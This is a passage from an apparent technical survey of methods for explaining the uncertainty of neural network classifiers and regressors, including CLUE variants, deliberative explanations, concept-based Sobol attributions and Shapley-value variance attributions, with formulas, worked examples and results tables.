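For most inputs, more than one change would make the network sure. Antorán and colleagues give the example of a woman over 45 in the COMPAS data with a felony charge and one previous conviction. The network became sure when the charge was a misdemeanour and she had no previous conviction. It also became sure when the person was a man between 25 and 45, with the charge and the conviction unchanged. A lawyer would probably regard the first change as relevant evidence and the second as a sign of bias in the model. Someone who ran CLUE once would see only one of them, depending on where the search started.

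Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021), in *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates*, responded with three extensions. One of them, δ-CLUE, starts the search from many random codes and keeps every solution within a distance δ of the original's code. They ran it 100 times on each of the eight MNIST digits the model was most uncertain about. With a larger δ, the model was more certain about the solutions, which were more varied but less like the original digit. Many of the 100 solutions were near-duplicates.

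∇-CLUE, or diverse CLUE, searches for k solutions at once and rewards them for differing from each other. It minimises

−λ·D(z₁, …, z_k) + average of the L(zᵢ),

where D measures diversity and λ sets how much diversity counts. For two solutions at a distance of s from each other, the measure they used is D = 1 − 1/(1 + s)². It is 0 if the solutions are identical, 0.75 if s is 1, and close to 1 if they are far apart. With ten solutions per input, diversity rose substantially on both MNIST and Credit, and the average uncertainty of the solutions rose only a little.

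GLAM-CLUE, for global amortised CLUE, explains a group of inputs together, for example by learning a single shift in latent space that moves all uncertain fours toward fours that the network is sure about. Learning the shift takes about 18 seconds, but applying it then takes about 0.02 seconds per digit, compared with 4.7 seconds for CLUE. The network still classified 98% of the altered fours as fours, compared with 87% for CLUE. But a single shift can describe only one cause of uncertainty, so it may suit neither group if the network is unsure about some fours because of a closed top and about others because of a missing stem. Ley and colleagues suggest dividing such inputs into clusters.

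Antorán Cabiscol had already grouped CLUE's explanations for the Credit data in this way. One cluster contained 815 clients who had paid one recent bill about four months late and missed another payment entirely. When CLUE changed these payments to more typical ones, the network's uncertainty fell, but so did its average predicted probability of default, from 60% to 35%. The altered records therefore look like those of lower-risk clients, so it is hard to separate an explanation of the uncertainty from an explanation of the prediction. He writes that the two may often be similar for classifiers, and that an explanation of uncertainty is useful only if the prediction stays the same. Antorán and colleagues later found that strictly keeping the prediction the same usually left more of the uncertainty unexplained.

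A diverse set of changes answers the objection well when the model is uncertain between alternatives. If CLUE can turn a digit into a clear 7 or a clear 9, showing both describes the ambiguity better than showing one. The set answers the objection less fully for the COMPAS defendant, because a list of changes that are each enough to make the model sure does not rank them by how much they contributed to the uncertainty. A more varied list also makes it harder to judge whether the model's reasons match people's, because one item is more likely to agree with a person's reason by chance. Ley and colleagues did not test their extensions on people, and write that such experiments would be desirable.

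A change may also work for only one version of the network. In *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, Duell and Fan (2026) point out that counterfactuals can quickly become invalid when developers update a model. They propose keeping only altered inputs that get a confident prediction with low variance, which lets them prove probabilistic guarantees that the explanation remains valid after an update. This rules out some of the competing changes for lack of stability, which doesn't make them any less likely to be the cause.

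### From an altered picture to a share for each pixel

CLUE's difference map shows how much each pixel changed, not how much it contributed to the uncertainty. If the autoencoder lightens a woman's hair and widens her smile, the map highlights both changes, even if her hair color didn't affect the network's uncertainty.

Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, addressed this at the company Featurespace by following the network's uncertainty along a path between two pictures. They first use an autoencoder to find a picture that resembles the original and that the network assigns to the same class with almost no uncertainty. If the network leans toward "smiling" for a face, for example, this is a similar face with an unmistakable smile. They then move in small steps from the latent code of the sure picture to that of the original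 and decode a picture at each step. Pixel i receives the share

A(i) = ∫ (∂H/∂xᵢ) · (dxᵢ/dα) dα,

where α runs from 0 at the sure picture to 1 at the original. The first factor is how strongly the entropy responds to the pixel at that point on the path, and the second is how fast the pixel is changing there. Their product is the entropy that the pixel adds in one step, and the integral sums the steps. Hair that changes without affecting the network gets a share of zero. The shares of all the pixels add up to the difference in entropy between the two pictures, which is nearly all of the original's entropy because the sure picture has almost none.

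Perez and colleagues tested the method on digits, pictures of clothing and CelebA, which contains photographs of celebrities' faces. For the faces, they trained separate networks to detect smiles, arched eyebrows and bags under the eyes. They blurred the pixels with the largest shares first and recorded how far the entropy fell. When the blurring had removed 10% of the image's information, uncertainty had fallen by 39% for smiles, 28% for eyebrows and 23% for bags under the eyes with the path method, compared with 3%, 5% and 1% with CLUE's difference maps.

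The test may be somewhat unfair to CLUE, which proposes both removing misleading features and adding missing ones, because blurring can only remove them. A better comparison is a straight path through pixel values, starting from the same picture the model is sure about. This path did as well as the path through latent space on digits, because the two pictures are already close, but it removed only 22% of the uncertainty about smiles. A straight path between two faces passes through blends that look like neither, and the network's outputs for these blends are not very informative about real faces.

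Perez and colleagues report that the highlighted pixels lie around the mouth, cheeks or eyebrows, depending on the task. A person who was unsure about a smile would probably look there too, but the researchers did not check this with people. Each pixel's share of the uncertainty also depends on the picture at the start of the path, which is one the model is sure about. Many faces similar to the uncertain one would qualify, so the problem of many valid counterfactuals remains.

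### Who decides what is realistic?

All of these methods rely on an autoencoder to separate realistic changes from unrealistic ones, and the autoencoder learns what is realistic only from its training data. An autoencoder trained on many dashed sevens can reproduce the dash, so if the search removes it, removing it must have lowered the total of uncertainty and distance. An autoencoder trained on no dashed sevens may drop the dash as soon as it encodes and decodes the digit, before the search begins. The difference map then highlights the dash whether or not the dash affects the network's uncertainty. The maps from the two autoencoders could look identical, but only the first would be evidence about the network.

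Antorán and colleagues observed this effect with autoencoders that were too small. Encoding and decoding an uncertain digit was enough to greatly reduce the network's uncertainty, because the autoencoder smoothed away the digit's unusual features. The explanations therefore highlighted what the autoencoder could not reproduce. Larger autoencoders kept more of the uncertainty and led to smaller, more relevant changes. Perez and colleagues likewise found that their results on digits and clothing levelled off once the latent code was long enough.

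These experiments varied the autoencoder's size and some details of its training, but not the collection of images it learned from. Ley and colleagues reused the autoencoders of Antorán and colleagues for MNIST and Credit, so their explanations rely on the same model of a realistic digit or client. We don't know whether an autoencoder trained on different people's handwriting or another bank's clients would lead to the same explanations. The tests on artificial data can't settle this, since they treat a generative model trained on the same dataset as the truth. Antorán Cabiscol warned that such a model may lose some of the variety in the real data, in which case good scores might not carry over to real tasks.

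The issue matters most for unusual people. In the Credit data, Antorán Cabiscol found a cluster of 1,407 clients for whom only education changed substantially, with the share holding an undergraduate degree rising from under 1% to almost 100%. The network's uncertainty fell slightly, and its predicted probability of default fell from 13% to 9%. The change is realistic in that many clients in the data have degrees. It may mean that the network had learned less about people without degrees, or that the autoencoder tends to turn clients into the most common kind. The explanation alone doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

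One solution is to drop the generative model. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a search for counterfactuals that uses the network's own epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to keep the altered input similar to the data the network was trained on. The result then doesn't depend on a second model's estimate of what is normal. But the search now relies on the network whose uncertainty is in question to judge which changes are realistic. Networks are often confidently wrong about unfamiliar inputs, so the search may accept changes that no person would consider realistic.

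## Birds, scenes and dogs: image regions and concepts that make a classifier hesitate

Methods that alter an image until the network becomes sure need a model of what realistic images look like, which is hard to build for photographs of 200 similar bird species. The method in *Deliberative Explanations* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2019) leaves the photograph unchanged and lists regions of it, each with two classes that the network is unsure between there. In one example, the network classified a black bird as a pelagic cormorant. In one region, which covers the bird's black legs and fan-shaped tail, the network was unsure between the common raven and the white-necked raven.

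Wang and Vasconcelos call a region together with its two classes an "insecurity". Neither class has to be the network's answer for the whole image, as with the ravens. An ordinary heatmap is less informative for such pictures because it tends to cover most of the bird and look much the same for every likely species.

### How the method finds a region and two classes

An image network reduces a photograph to a coarse grid, 14 by 14 in the VGG16 network that Wang and Vasconcelos used most, with a list of activations for each cell. To find how much a cell contributes to an output, the method multiplies each activation by how strongly the output responds to it and adds up the products. It does this for the probability of each class and for a difficulty score, a number between 0 and 1 that is high for images that are hard to classify. It then multiplies three of the resulting maps:

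m_ab(i, j) = m_a(i, j) · m_b(i, j) · m_s(i, j).

Here m_a and m_b are the contributions of the cell (i, j) to classes a and b, and m_s is its contribution to the difficulty score. The product is large only if all three are large. The cells where the product exceeds a threshold form the region. To limit the number of pairs, the method considers only the network's five most probable classes, and in each cell only the three with the largest contributions.

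Suppose a network is unsure whether a bird is a glaucous gull or a herring gull. In this invented example, the white belly contributes 0.8 to one species, 0.7 to the other and 0.9 to the difficulty, for a product of 0.50. The wingtips contribute 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3, for a product of 0.03. With a threshold of 0.3, the explanation highlights only the belly.

Wang and Vasconcelos tried three difficulty scores. Two come from the classifier's output: its predictive entropy, scaled between 0 and 1, and one minus its top probability. The third, which they call hardness, comes from a separate network trained alongside the classifier to predict which images will be difficult. A map based on hardness therefore explains the second network's prediction of difficulty, not the classifier's uncertainty.

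### Building an answer key from shared attributes

Checking such explanations requires knowing which regions are ambiguous. Wang and Vasconcelos worked this out from two collections in which people had labelled parts of the images. CUB200 contains photographs of 200 bird species. Annotators marked up to 15 parts of each bird, such as the belly and tail, and recorded attributes such as color and shape. ADE20K contains images of more than 1,000 kinds of scene, with outlines of 150 kinds of object.

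A bird part counts as ambiguous between two species if its attributes are similar in both. If φ_a and φ_b are the distributions of an attribute in species a and b, the similarity is

exp(−[KL(φ_a‖φ_b) + KL(φ_b‖φ_a)]),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose annotators call the belly white in 90% of the photographs of one species and grey in the rest. If the split is 80 to 20 in a second species, the similarity is 0.92. If it is 20 to 80, the similarity is 0.08. Wang and Vasconcelos averaged this number over a part's attributes and declared the top 20% of all combinations of a part and two species ambiguous.

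For scenes, they treated each object as a part and used only its frequency in each class of scene. They ignored objects that appear in 30% or fewer of a class's scenes, averaged the frequencies for each pair of classes, and labeled the top 1% of combinations ambiguous. In their example of a bedroom that might also be a living room, the shared parts are the wall, floor, ceiling and window.

### How well the regions match

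Wang and Vasconcelos explained only the 100 test images with the highest difficulty scores in each collection. For the birds, they measured precision: of the marked parts inside a region, the share that the answer key lists as ambiguous for the two species. Precision was about 20% for random regions, roughly 40% to 50% for regions from VGG16, and considerably higher for those from ResNet50. Since both networks classify about equally well, they suggest that ResNet50 deliberates in a more human-like way, but they found no clear difference between the networks on scenes.

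For the scenes, they measured overlap as the area shared by a region and the ambiguous object, divided by the total area the two cover. The table shows the average overlap for VGG16 with different difficulty maps in the product.

| Difficulty map | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| None | 23.3% |
| Predictive entropy | 20.7% |
| One minus top probability | 21.8% |
| Hardness, from a separate network | 23.8% |

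Both measures of the classifier's own uncertainty made the match worse than leaving difficulty out. Hardness improved it by half a percentage point, but the score without a difficulty map varied by about 0.8 points between runs. A more elaborate way of computing the contributions raised the overlap from 23.8% to 24.3%. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the conference that published the paper, called this improvement "rather small".

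Wang and Vasconcelos (2023), in *A Generalized Explanation Framework for Visualization of Deep Learning Model Predictions*, again found that only the separately trained score improved these explanations. They take this as a sign that a classifier's own difficulty scores are not always reliable. That is sensible if the aim is to find parts that look alike in two species. But a method meant to explain why the classifier is uncertain needs to explain the classifier's own entropy. It should not replace that entropy just because the resulting regions disagree with the labels, since the disagreement may be a true finding about the classifier.

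### Does the network deliberate as people do?

Wang and Vasconcelos infer from their results that the deliberations of modern networks correlate with human reasoning. They argue that the image regions where a network is uncertain coincide with attributes that classes share, and that people find these attributes ambiguous too.

The coincidence partly follows from the formula. A product of two class maps is large where the image has features that count toward both classes, and the two classes will often share these features. Two results support this reading. In the scene results, the overlap was almost as high without any measure of difficulty, and in the 2023 article, a three-class version of the method had higher precision than the two-class version. Wang and Vasconcelos suggest that multiplying more maps lowers the risk of missing common attributes. The scores therefore suggest that the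 networks learned which parts of similar species look alike, but they give little evidence of what made a network unsure of a particular photograph.

Shared attributes are also a poor proxy for what makes people unsure. Adult glaucous and herring gulls both have white bellies, but the herring gull has black wingtips and the glaucous gull has pale ones. A birdwatcher who can see the wingtips has no reason to hesitate because of the belly. If the wingtips are out of the picture, she may well hesitate, but she would give the missing wingtips as the reason. The answer key lists the belly as ambiguous in both cases because it compares species, not photographs, so it also can't account for blur or shadow. The bedroom example has the same problem, since few people would say that a wall made them wonder whether they were looking at a living room.

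A teaching experiment in the 2023 article suggests that people rely on the parts that differ. Wang and Vasconcelos changed the formula to highlight regions that count strongly toward one species and weakly toward the other, and that make classification easy. Students who could not tell a hooded warbler from a Kentucky warbler studied ten pairs of photographs with these regions highlighted, then classified new birds with 95% accuracy. Accuracy was 77% when the whole photographs were highlighted and 60% when the highlighted regions were random. If people identify similar birds by the parts that differ, their doubts probably arise when those parts are hidden or unclear.

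The most direct evidence about people comes from a preliminary test on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers saw a highlighted region without the rest of the picture, next to one photograph from each of five classes, and chose the two classes the region most likely belonged to. They chose the method's pair for 51.9% of the highlighted regions and 26.3% of random crops of the same size. Random guessing would match the pair 10% of the time. Workers agreed with each other on 59.4% of the regions, not much more often than they chose the method's pair.

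This is good evidence that people and the network detect the same resemblances in the same places, but it is weaker if the other three classes were very different birds, because workers could then have found the pair by general resemblance. The test also didn't record doubt. Workers had to choose two classes or answer "don't know" even if they felt sure of one, and nobody asked whether the region would have made them hesitate over the whole bird. A better test would show people the whole photograph, ask which species they were torn between, and have them mark the region responsible.

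The 2023 article gives some evidence that the regions are faithful to the network. When an image was shifted by up to ten pixels, the regions found before and after the shift almost always overlapped by more than 75%. Explanations from trained networks also matched the answer key better than those from networks with random weights. These checks show that the explanations are stable and depend on what the network learned, but not that the regions cause the uncertainty. Testing that would require blurring or replacing a region and measuring whether the uncertainty falls.

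### Concepts that recur across images

A region paired with two classes doesn't show which property of the region matters. The raven-like tail might be ambiguous because of its color or its shape. The attribute labels in CUB200 suggest an answer, but most image collections don't have such labels. To learn what generally makes a network unsure, an engineer would also have to look through the regions of thousands of images one by one.

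Roberts, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Conceptualizing Uncertainty*, address both problems by looking for patterns in a network's activations that recur across images. Their example is a photograph of a white wolf. The classifier had learned ten breeds of dog, so it could not answer "wolf" and chose "Samoyed", a fluffy white breed. The important concepts are a Samoyed's ears, face and legs in the explanation of the prediction, and a wolf's head, fur and legs in the explanation of the uncertainty.

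The method works as follows:

1. Run each image through the classifier many times with Monte Carlo dropout and calculate the predictive entropy.
2. Fit two bell curves to the entropies, one for images the classifier is sure about and one for images it is unsure about. This gives each image a probability f of belonging to the unsure group.
3. Cut the images into patches, collect each patch's activations from a pretrained network, and find a small set of patterns that can approximately rebuild them. Do this separately for the two groups.
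4. Vary the amount of each pattern in an image and measure how much f changes.
5. Average the results over all images in a group to get an account of the whole dataset.

The third step uses non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a table of activations A by a product:

A ≈ W Vᵀ.

Each row of A contains the activations of one patch. V contains the patterns, and W contains the amount of each pattern in each patch. Because none of the numbers are negative, the method can build a patch only by adding patterns, for example, 0.7 of pattern 3 plus 0.2 of pattern 8. Each pattern is a direction in the space of activations, which Roberts and colleagues call a concept. A person can guess what a concept represents by looking at the patches that contain the most of it.

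The fourth step gives concept k a share called the total Sobol index:

S_k = (average variance of f when only concept k varies) / (variance of f when all concepts vary).

If f has a variance of 0.10 when everything varies, and an average variance of 0.04 when only the wolf-like fur varies, the fur's share is 40%. If two concepts raise f only when they occur together, their joint effect counts toward both, so the shares can add up to more than 100%.

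### Rejecting images, filtering noise and finding bias

Roberts and colleagues first used the concepts to decide which images a classifier should refuse to classify. Each of their 20 runs used 1,000 images, 40% of them from classes the classifier had never seen. The usual rule is to reject the images with the highest uncertainty first. Their best rule also checked whether an image's most prominent concept came from the sure or the unsure group. Averaged over all rejection rates, the classifier was more accurate on the remaining images with this rule than with any rule based on uncertainty alone. The advantage over total entropy was very consistent, with a p-value below one in a million, but that doesn't measure how large it was. Once more than about 20% of the images were rejected, using the concepts also removed more of the images from unfamiliar classes.

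The rule multiplies f by +1 if an image's most prominent concept comes from the unsure group and by −1 if it comes from the sure group, then rejects the images with the highest values first. Taken literally, however, it has the odd effect of rejecting the least uncertain images first among those with a "sure" concept. The improvement probably comes from dividing the images into two groups, not from how the rule ranks them within each group.

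The second experiment tested a dog-breed classifier on 150 images of unfamiliar things and 1,000 dog photographs, about a tenth of which had random distortions such as blur. Images of unfamiliar things may be worth adding to the training data, but badly distorted photographs are not. A classifier can be uncertain about both, so its uncertainty alone is a poor guide to which images to keep. Roberts and colleagues instead summed either the importance or the amount of the concepts that represented noise, and discarded the images with the highest sums first. Higher scores mean that a method was better at keeping useful images.

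| Distortion | Total entropy | Epistemic part | Concept importance | Concept amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 79.6 | 82.6 | 85.6 | 89.0 |
| Motion blur | 77.5 | 80.4 | 87.0 | 89.2 |
| Radial blur | 82.2 | 73.1 | 85.2 | 86.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 82.3 | 70.8 | 85.1 | 88.8 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 77.2 | 76.7 | 85.4 | 88.9 |
| Wave noise | 80.8 | 87.8 | 88.3 | 88.3 |
| Average | 79.9 | 78.5 | 86.1 | 88.4 |

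The concepts did better than the uncertainty measures on every distortion, but the comparison is somewhat unfair. In practice, a person would look at the patches and pick out the concepts that represent noise. Roberts and colleagues simulated this person with a small classifier trained to recognize noisy patches, whereas the uncertainty measures involved no such training. The results show that noise has its own recognizable directions in the network's activations, but not that a person would find them or that the method beats an ordinary noise detector with the same training.

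The amount of a concept was also a better guide than its importance, even though importance is meant to explain the uncertainty. Roberts and colleagues suspect that varying one concept has little effect when an image is already very uncertain. Suppose a classifier is uncertain about a photograph both because it shows a wolf and because it is badly blurred. The classifier would stay uncertain if we only removed the blur or only replaced the wolf with a Samoyed, so each cause would be given little importance even though either is enough to make the classifier uncertain.

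In their third experiment, they trained BERT, a language model, to predict people's occupations from short biographies, and examined the biographies it classified as physicians'. Concept 6 was the most important one for the uncertain biographies. In two excerpts that activated it, the highlighted words included female pronouns, but also "co-founder" and "sleep medicine specialist". The dataset also recorded each person's gender, and concept 6 had the strongest correlation with it of any concept, at 0.3.

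Removing concept 6 changed some predictions, mainly for professors and chiropractors whom the model had mistaken for physicians. It also improved equalized odds, a measure of whether a model makes errors at similar rates for different groups, by 0.0027. This is small, but correcting every biography misclassified as a physician's would have improved it by only 0.0069. Roberts and colleagues do not report whether the model also became less uncertain, so the evidence that the concept causes uncertainty still comes from its Sobol index.

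### Who names a concept?

The method finds concept 6 but does not name it. Roberts and colleagues interpreted it as gender because the highlighted words included female pronouns and no other concept correlated more strongly with the gender labels. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation, so the concept must also contain much besides gender. They report no comparison with other properties of the biographies, such as seniority or writing style, which might fit the concept better. A name checked against only one set of labels can therefore reflect the choice of labels in the dataset as much as it reflects the model.

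The wolf raises a similar problem. Legs appear in both explanations, labelled as a Samoyed's legs for the prediction and a wolf's legs for the uncertainty. Someone who did not know the animal was a wolf might have described both as white, furry legs. The label "wolf's legs" makes the classifier seem uncertain for the same reason as a person who suspects the animal is not a dog, but the classifier might have responded to the length of the legs or to how often such legs appear in front of snow.

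Several checks could make naming less dependent on expectations. Several people could name a concept from its patches alone, without knowing the classes or each other's answers. If they agree, others could use the name to predict which new images contain the concept. Researchers could then change the named property, for example by replacing the snow with grass, and check whether the concept's activation and the uncertainty also change. The experiments by Roberts and colleagues include none of these checks, but a name that passed all of them would be a much better basis for comparing the network's reasons with human ones.

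Another approach is to choose the names before training. Concept bottleneck models first predict a list of concepts that people can understand, such as "hooked bill" or "white forehead", and then classify the image from this list alone. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) gives each class a prototype that specifies which concepts should be present, and measures uncertainty by the distance from the prototypes. If a bird matches a species on everything except its bill, people can see from the list that the bill is the reason for the uncertainty.

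This convenience often reduces accuracy, and the fixed list limits what an explanation can contain. If blur makes the model unsure but "blurred" is not on the list, the explanation may instead attribute the uncertainty to the bird's bill or forehead. It would then sound like something a birdwatcher might say but omit the actual cause. In Roberts and colleagues' method, blur can have its own direction, though some directions may have no obvious name.

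A direction without a name can still be useful. The rule for rejecting images uses concepts that don't need names, and an engineer could collect more training images that contain an unnamed concept to see whether the uncertainty falls. But an unnamed direction cannot count as a human match, because we cannot compare it with the reasons people give. If it also has a large effect on the uncertainty, it may be part of the explainability gap.

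A concept that nobody can name may also be a side effect of how the method divides up the activations. In the rejection experiment, Roberts and colleagues used 35 concepts for the unsure group and 55 for the sure group, and they cut all images into patches of a fixed size. Blur and fur might merge into one nameless direction if there were fewer concepts, or separate into two recognizable ones if the patches were smaller. Adding up the shares of all nameless concepts would not measure how much of a network's uncertainty has no human equivalent, because total Sobol indices count joint effects more than once. To estimate that, researchers would have to repeat the analysis with different numbers of concepts and patch sizes, and check which nameless directions persist.

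## Testing uncertainty attributions where the true cause is known

Nobody knows exactly why a network is unsure about a photograph of a wolf, so nobody can check whether an explanation is right. Researchers can instead generate data themselves and choose which features make the answer unpredictable. In *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2025), Iversen, Witzke and colleagues did this for regression, in which a network predicts a number, such as a price, instead of a class. Their best method ranked all five planted sources of noise above 70 other features. But this kind of test doesn't directly test whether an attribution is faithful to the model, because it compares the attribution with the data, and the model may not have learned what the researchers planted.

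### A network that predicts the size of its errors

An ordinary regression network has one output, its prediction. Iversen and colleagues add a second output for the variance of the true answer around that prediction. An existing network only needs one more column of weights in its last layer and some further training. It then produces a bell curve for each input, with a mean μ and a variance σ², and the variance serves as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. Training minimises

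L = Σ [log σᵢ² + (yᵢ − μᵢ)² / σᵢ²],

where the sum runs over the training examples and yᵢ is the true answer for example i.

The network can learn to predict variance without being given the noise level of each example. Suppose a prediction is off by 3, so the squared error is 9. The example adds 9 to the loss if the predicted variance is 1, about 3.2 if it is 9, and about 4.7 if it is 100. The loss is therefore higher when the predicted variance is too small or too large. For a group of identical inputs, the variance that minimizes the loss is their average squared error.

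Training on this loss from the start can be unstable. Large networks often shrink the variance too far, or fail to predict the answer and model all its variation as noise. Iversen and colleagues therefore train the network on squared error alone before switching to the full loss.

Once the network has a variance output, any ordinary attribution method can explain it. Iversen and colleagues tried integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and a method that uses Shapley values. Integrated gradients adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature along a straight path from a baseline input to the real one. LRP passes the output backward through the network and divides it at each layer according to what each unit contributed.

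### Dividing the variance among the features

A Shapley value is a feature's average effect on the output over all the orders in which the features could be added. *N* is the set of all p features, and v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are known. The share of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S ⊆ N that do not contain j. The first factor is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j.

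Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, and has learned to predict a mean of 3a and a variance of 1 + b². We want to explain its output at a = 2 and b = 3, and we set any unknown feature to a baseline of zero.

| Known features | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Only a | 6 | 1 |
| Only b | 0 | 10 |
| Both | 6 | 10 |

The variance rises from 1 to 10. Adding b raises it by 9 whether or not a is already known, so b gets all 9 units. For the mean, a gets all 6 units.

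If the variance were 1 + ab, neither feature would raise it alone, but together they would raise it from 1 to 7, and each would get half of the increase, or 3 units. The shares also depend on the baseline. In the original example, b's value of 3 adds uncertainty compared with a baseline of 0. If the baseline for b were 4 instead, the variance would fall from 17 to 10, and b would get −7.

InfoSHAP, Watson and colleagues' 2023 method, divides entropy instead of variance among the features. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* describes its v(S) as the average entropy of the prediction when the features in S keep their values and the others vary. A positive share means that a feature makes this prediction less certain than average. The same paper extends this to predictions with several parts, such as the temperatures at noon and at 1 p.m. Explaining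 each temperature separately would give a share of zero to a feature that affects only how the two vary together.

### Five noise features among 75

Iversen and colleagues generated 41,500 records with 75 features each. Seventy features determined the average answer, and the other five determined only how much noise was added to it, through a formula with squares and products of the features. They trained a network on 32,000 of the records and then explained its variance on three groups of 200 test records: those with the highest predicted variance, those with the lowest, and a random selection.

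They compared their three methods with InfoSHAP and with CLUE's counterfactual search. They averaged each method's attributions over a group and recorded the fraction of the five noise features that ranked in the top five. In the table, the first number in each cell is this fraction, and the second is the noise features' share of the total attribution. Random guessing would score about 7% on both.

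| Method | Highest variance | Random | Lowest variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of the variance | 100% / 54% | 100% / 54% | 100% / 62% |
| LRP of the variance | 100% / 48% | 97% / 47% | 100% / 23% |
| Integrated gradients of the variance | 100% / 51% | 100% / 44% | 98% / 19% |
| InfoSHAP | 60% / 11% | 55% / 10% | 58% / 11% |
| CLUE | 85% / 8% | 5% / 7% | 2% / 6% |

CLUE found most of the noise features when the network's uncertainty was high but almost none when it was low. This is partly because CLUE is designed to find ways to remove uncertainty, and a prediction with low uncertainty has little to remove. Even for the most uncertain records, though, CLUE spread its attribution almost evenly over all 75 features.

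The result for InfoSHAP is harder to interpret, because Iversen and colleagues ran it on decision trees instead of the network. A low score could mean that the attributions were poor or that the trees had not learned the noise. The score also differs between versions of the paper. In the May 2024 revision of the preprint (Iversen, Witzke and colleagues, 2023), InfoSHAP found none of the five noise features. That preprint describes training the trees on the first model's errors, while the published version describes using the logarithm of the squared errors. Errors average about zero however widely they spread, so a model trained on the raw errors would have trouble learning where the noise is. If this accounts for the change, InfoSHAP's earlier ranking mostly reflected how the researchers had implemented a competing method.

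Explaining single records is harder than finding the causes that matter across a whole group. On the same kind of data, Shapley values placed 70% of the noise features in the top five for an average record, compared with 49% for InfoSHAP and 7% for CLUE. Some of the misses may be correct, because the answer key lists all five noise features for every record, even though a noise feature near its baseline value adds almost nothing to that record's variance. In the example with variance 1 + b², a faithful attribution gives b a share of zero when b is zero.

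Iversen and colleagues also added five noise features to three real tables of data on red wines, aircraft control and law students. Shapley values of the variance identified between 85% and 93% of these features in individual records. InfoSHAP did as well on two of the tables when the noise followed the complicated formula and the researchers had copied each training record 50 times with fresh noise. Its disadvantage elsewhere may therefore come partly from a lack of data.

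### Two digits and a face

In an image test, Iversen and colleagues placed two handwritten digits in different corners of a black square. The white digit set the average of the answer and the grey digit set its standard deviation. For example, with a white 7 and a grey 2, the answer was 7 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2. A good explanation of the variance should highlight the grey digit.

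| Method | Share on the grey digit | Share on the white digit |
|---|---|---|
| LRP of the variance | 94% | 3% |
| InfoSHAP | 55% | 18% |
| Shapley values of the variance | 54% | 13% |
| CLUE | 43% | 27% |
| Integrated gradients of the variance | 38% | 62% |

LRP clearly performed best here, although Shapley values had performed best on tabular data. Integrated gradients put most of its attribution on the wrong digit. Both methods explained the same network, so the choice of attribution method alone can determine whether an explanation looks right.

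The 2024 preprint also contains an experiment on real faces that is not in the published version. Iversen and colleagues added a variance output to MiVOLO, a network that estimates people's ages, and trained it further on the IMDB-clean photo collection. The explanations of the variance mainly highlighted the eyes, mouth, nose and forehead, most strongly when an emotional expression distorted them.

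Iversen and colleagues judged the explanations only by eye, and they call these sources of uncertainty reasonable. Most people would probably agree that a grimace makes it harder to guess someone's age. But the same parts of the face also show most of the visible signs of age, so an explanation of the predicted age might look much the same. A better test would compare photographs of the same people with neutral and distorted faces to see whether the predicted variance rises with the grimace.

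### Other ways to divide up uncertainty

Roberts and colleagues calculated Sobol indices for their concepts. These indices come from sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs and usually describes a whole dataset rather than a single prediction.

Gradient-based methods trace uncertainty backward through the network. UA-Backprop, by Hanjing Wang and colleagues, does this for Bayesian networks that classify images. Iversen and colleagues report that it divides all the uncertainty among the pixels and gives none a negative share.

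The full method in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (Bley and colleagues, 2024) also counts the covariance between features' contributions, which a feature-by-feature variance omits. Suppose feature a contributes +1 in one ensemble member and −1 in another, while feature b contributes −1 and +1. Both members predict 0, so they agree. But each feature's contribution has a variance of 1, and adding these variances would give an uncertainty of 2. The covariance is −1 and counts twice in the total, which brings the uncertainty to 0. An explanation that includes covariance can show that one feature's uncertainty offsets another's.

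Bley and colleagues report that their method gives substantially more faithful explanations than simply applying ordinary attribution methods to the uncertainty. But it explains disagreement within an ensemble, so it cannot replace an explanation of noise in the data.

### Why no single score ranks the methods

Researchers had judged uncertainty attributions in so many ways that their results were hard to compare, so in March 2026 Schiller and colleagues proposed a common framework. They adapted four properties from an established list of twelve properties of good explanations, and added a fifth, conveyance, specific to uncertainty.

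| Property | What it requires | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The attribution reflects how the model arrives at its uncertainty | Feature flipping |
| Consistency | Repeated runs on one input give the same attribution | Similarity between runs, by size and by rank |
| Continuity | Similar inputs get similar attributions | Relative change after a small change to the input |
| Compactness | The attribution concentrates on a few features | Entropy of the shares |
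| Conveyance | Added uncertainty shows up in the right features | Rise in rank of an altered feature, and similarity to a calculated attribution |

Feature flipping, their measure of faithfulness, works as follows:

1. Calculate the uncertainty of a prediction and sort the features from the largest share to the smallest.
2. Remove the information in the top feature. In a table, replace its value with one drawn from the training data, given the other features. In an image, blur it.
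3. Record the uncertainty and repeat with the next feature.
4. Plot the uncertainty against the number of features removed and calculate the area under the curve. A smaller area is better.

In the example with variance 1 + b², suppose that removing a feature sets it to zero. Removing b first lowers the variance from 10 to 1, and then removing a changes nothing, so the area is 6.5. If a is removed first, the variance stays at 10 until b is removed, so the area is 15.5.

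Schiller and colleagues tested the framework on wine ratings with 11 features and on MNIST digits. They estimated uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout and Monte Carlo dropconnect, which switches off random connections instead of units. For both, they calculated the variance of each feature's attributions, which is valid only if the attribution method itself is not random. They still included LIME, which fits a simple model to random variations of the input, and a version of Shapley values based on random sampling, to test whether the problem would show up in the measures.

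The table shows most of the results for wine with Monte Carlo dropout.

| Measure | LRP | Integrated gradients | Sampled Shapley values | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature flipping (lower is better) | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
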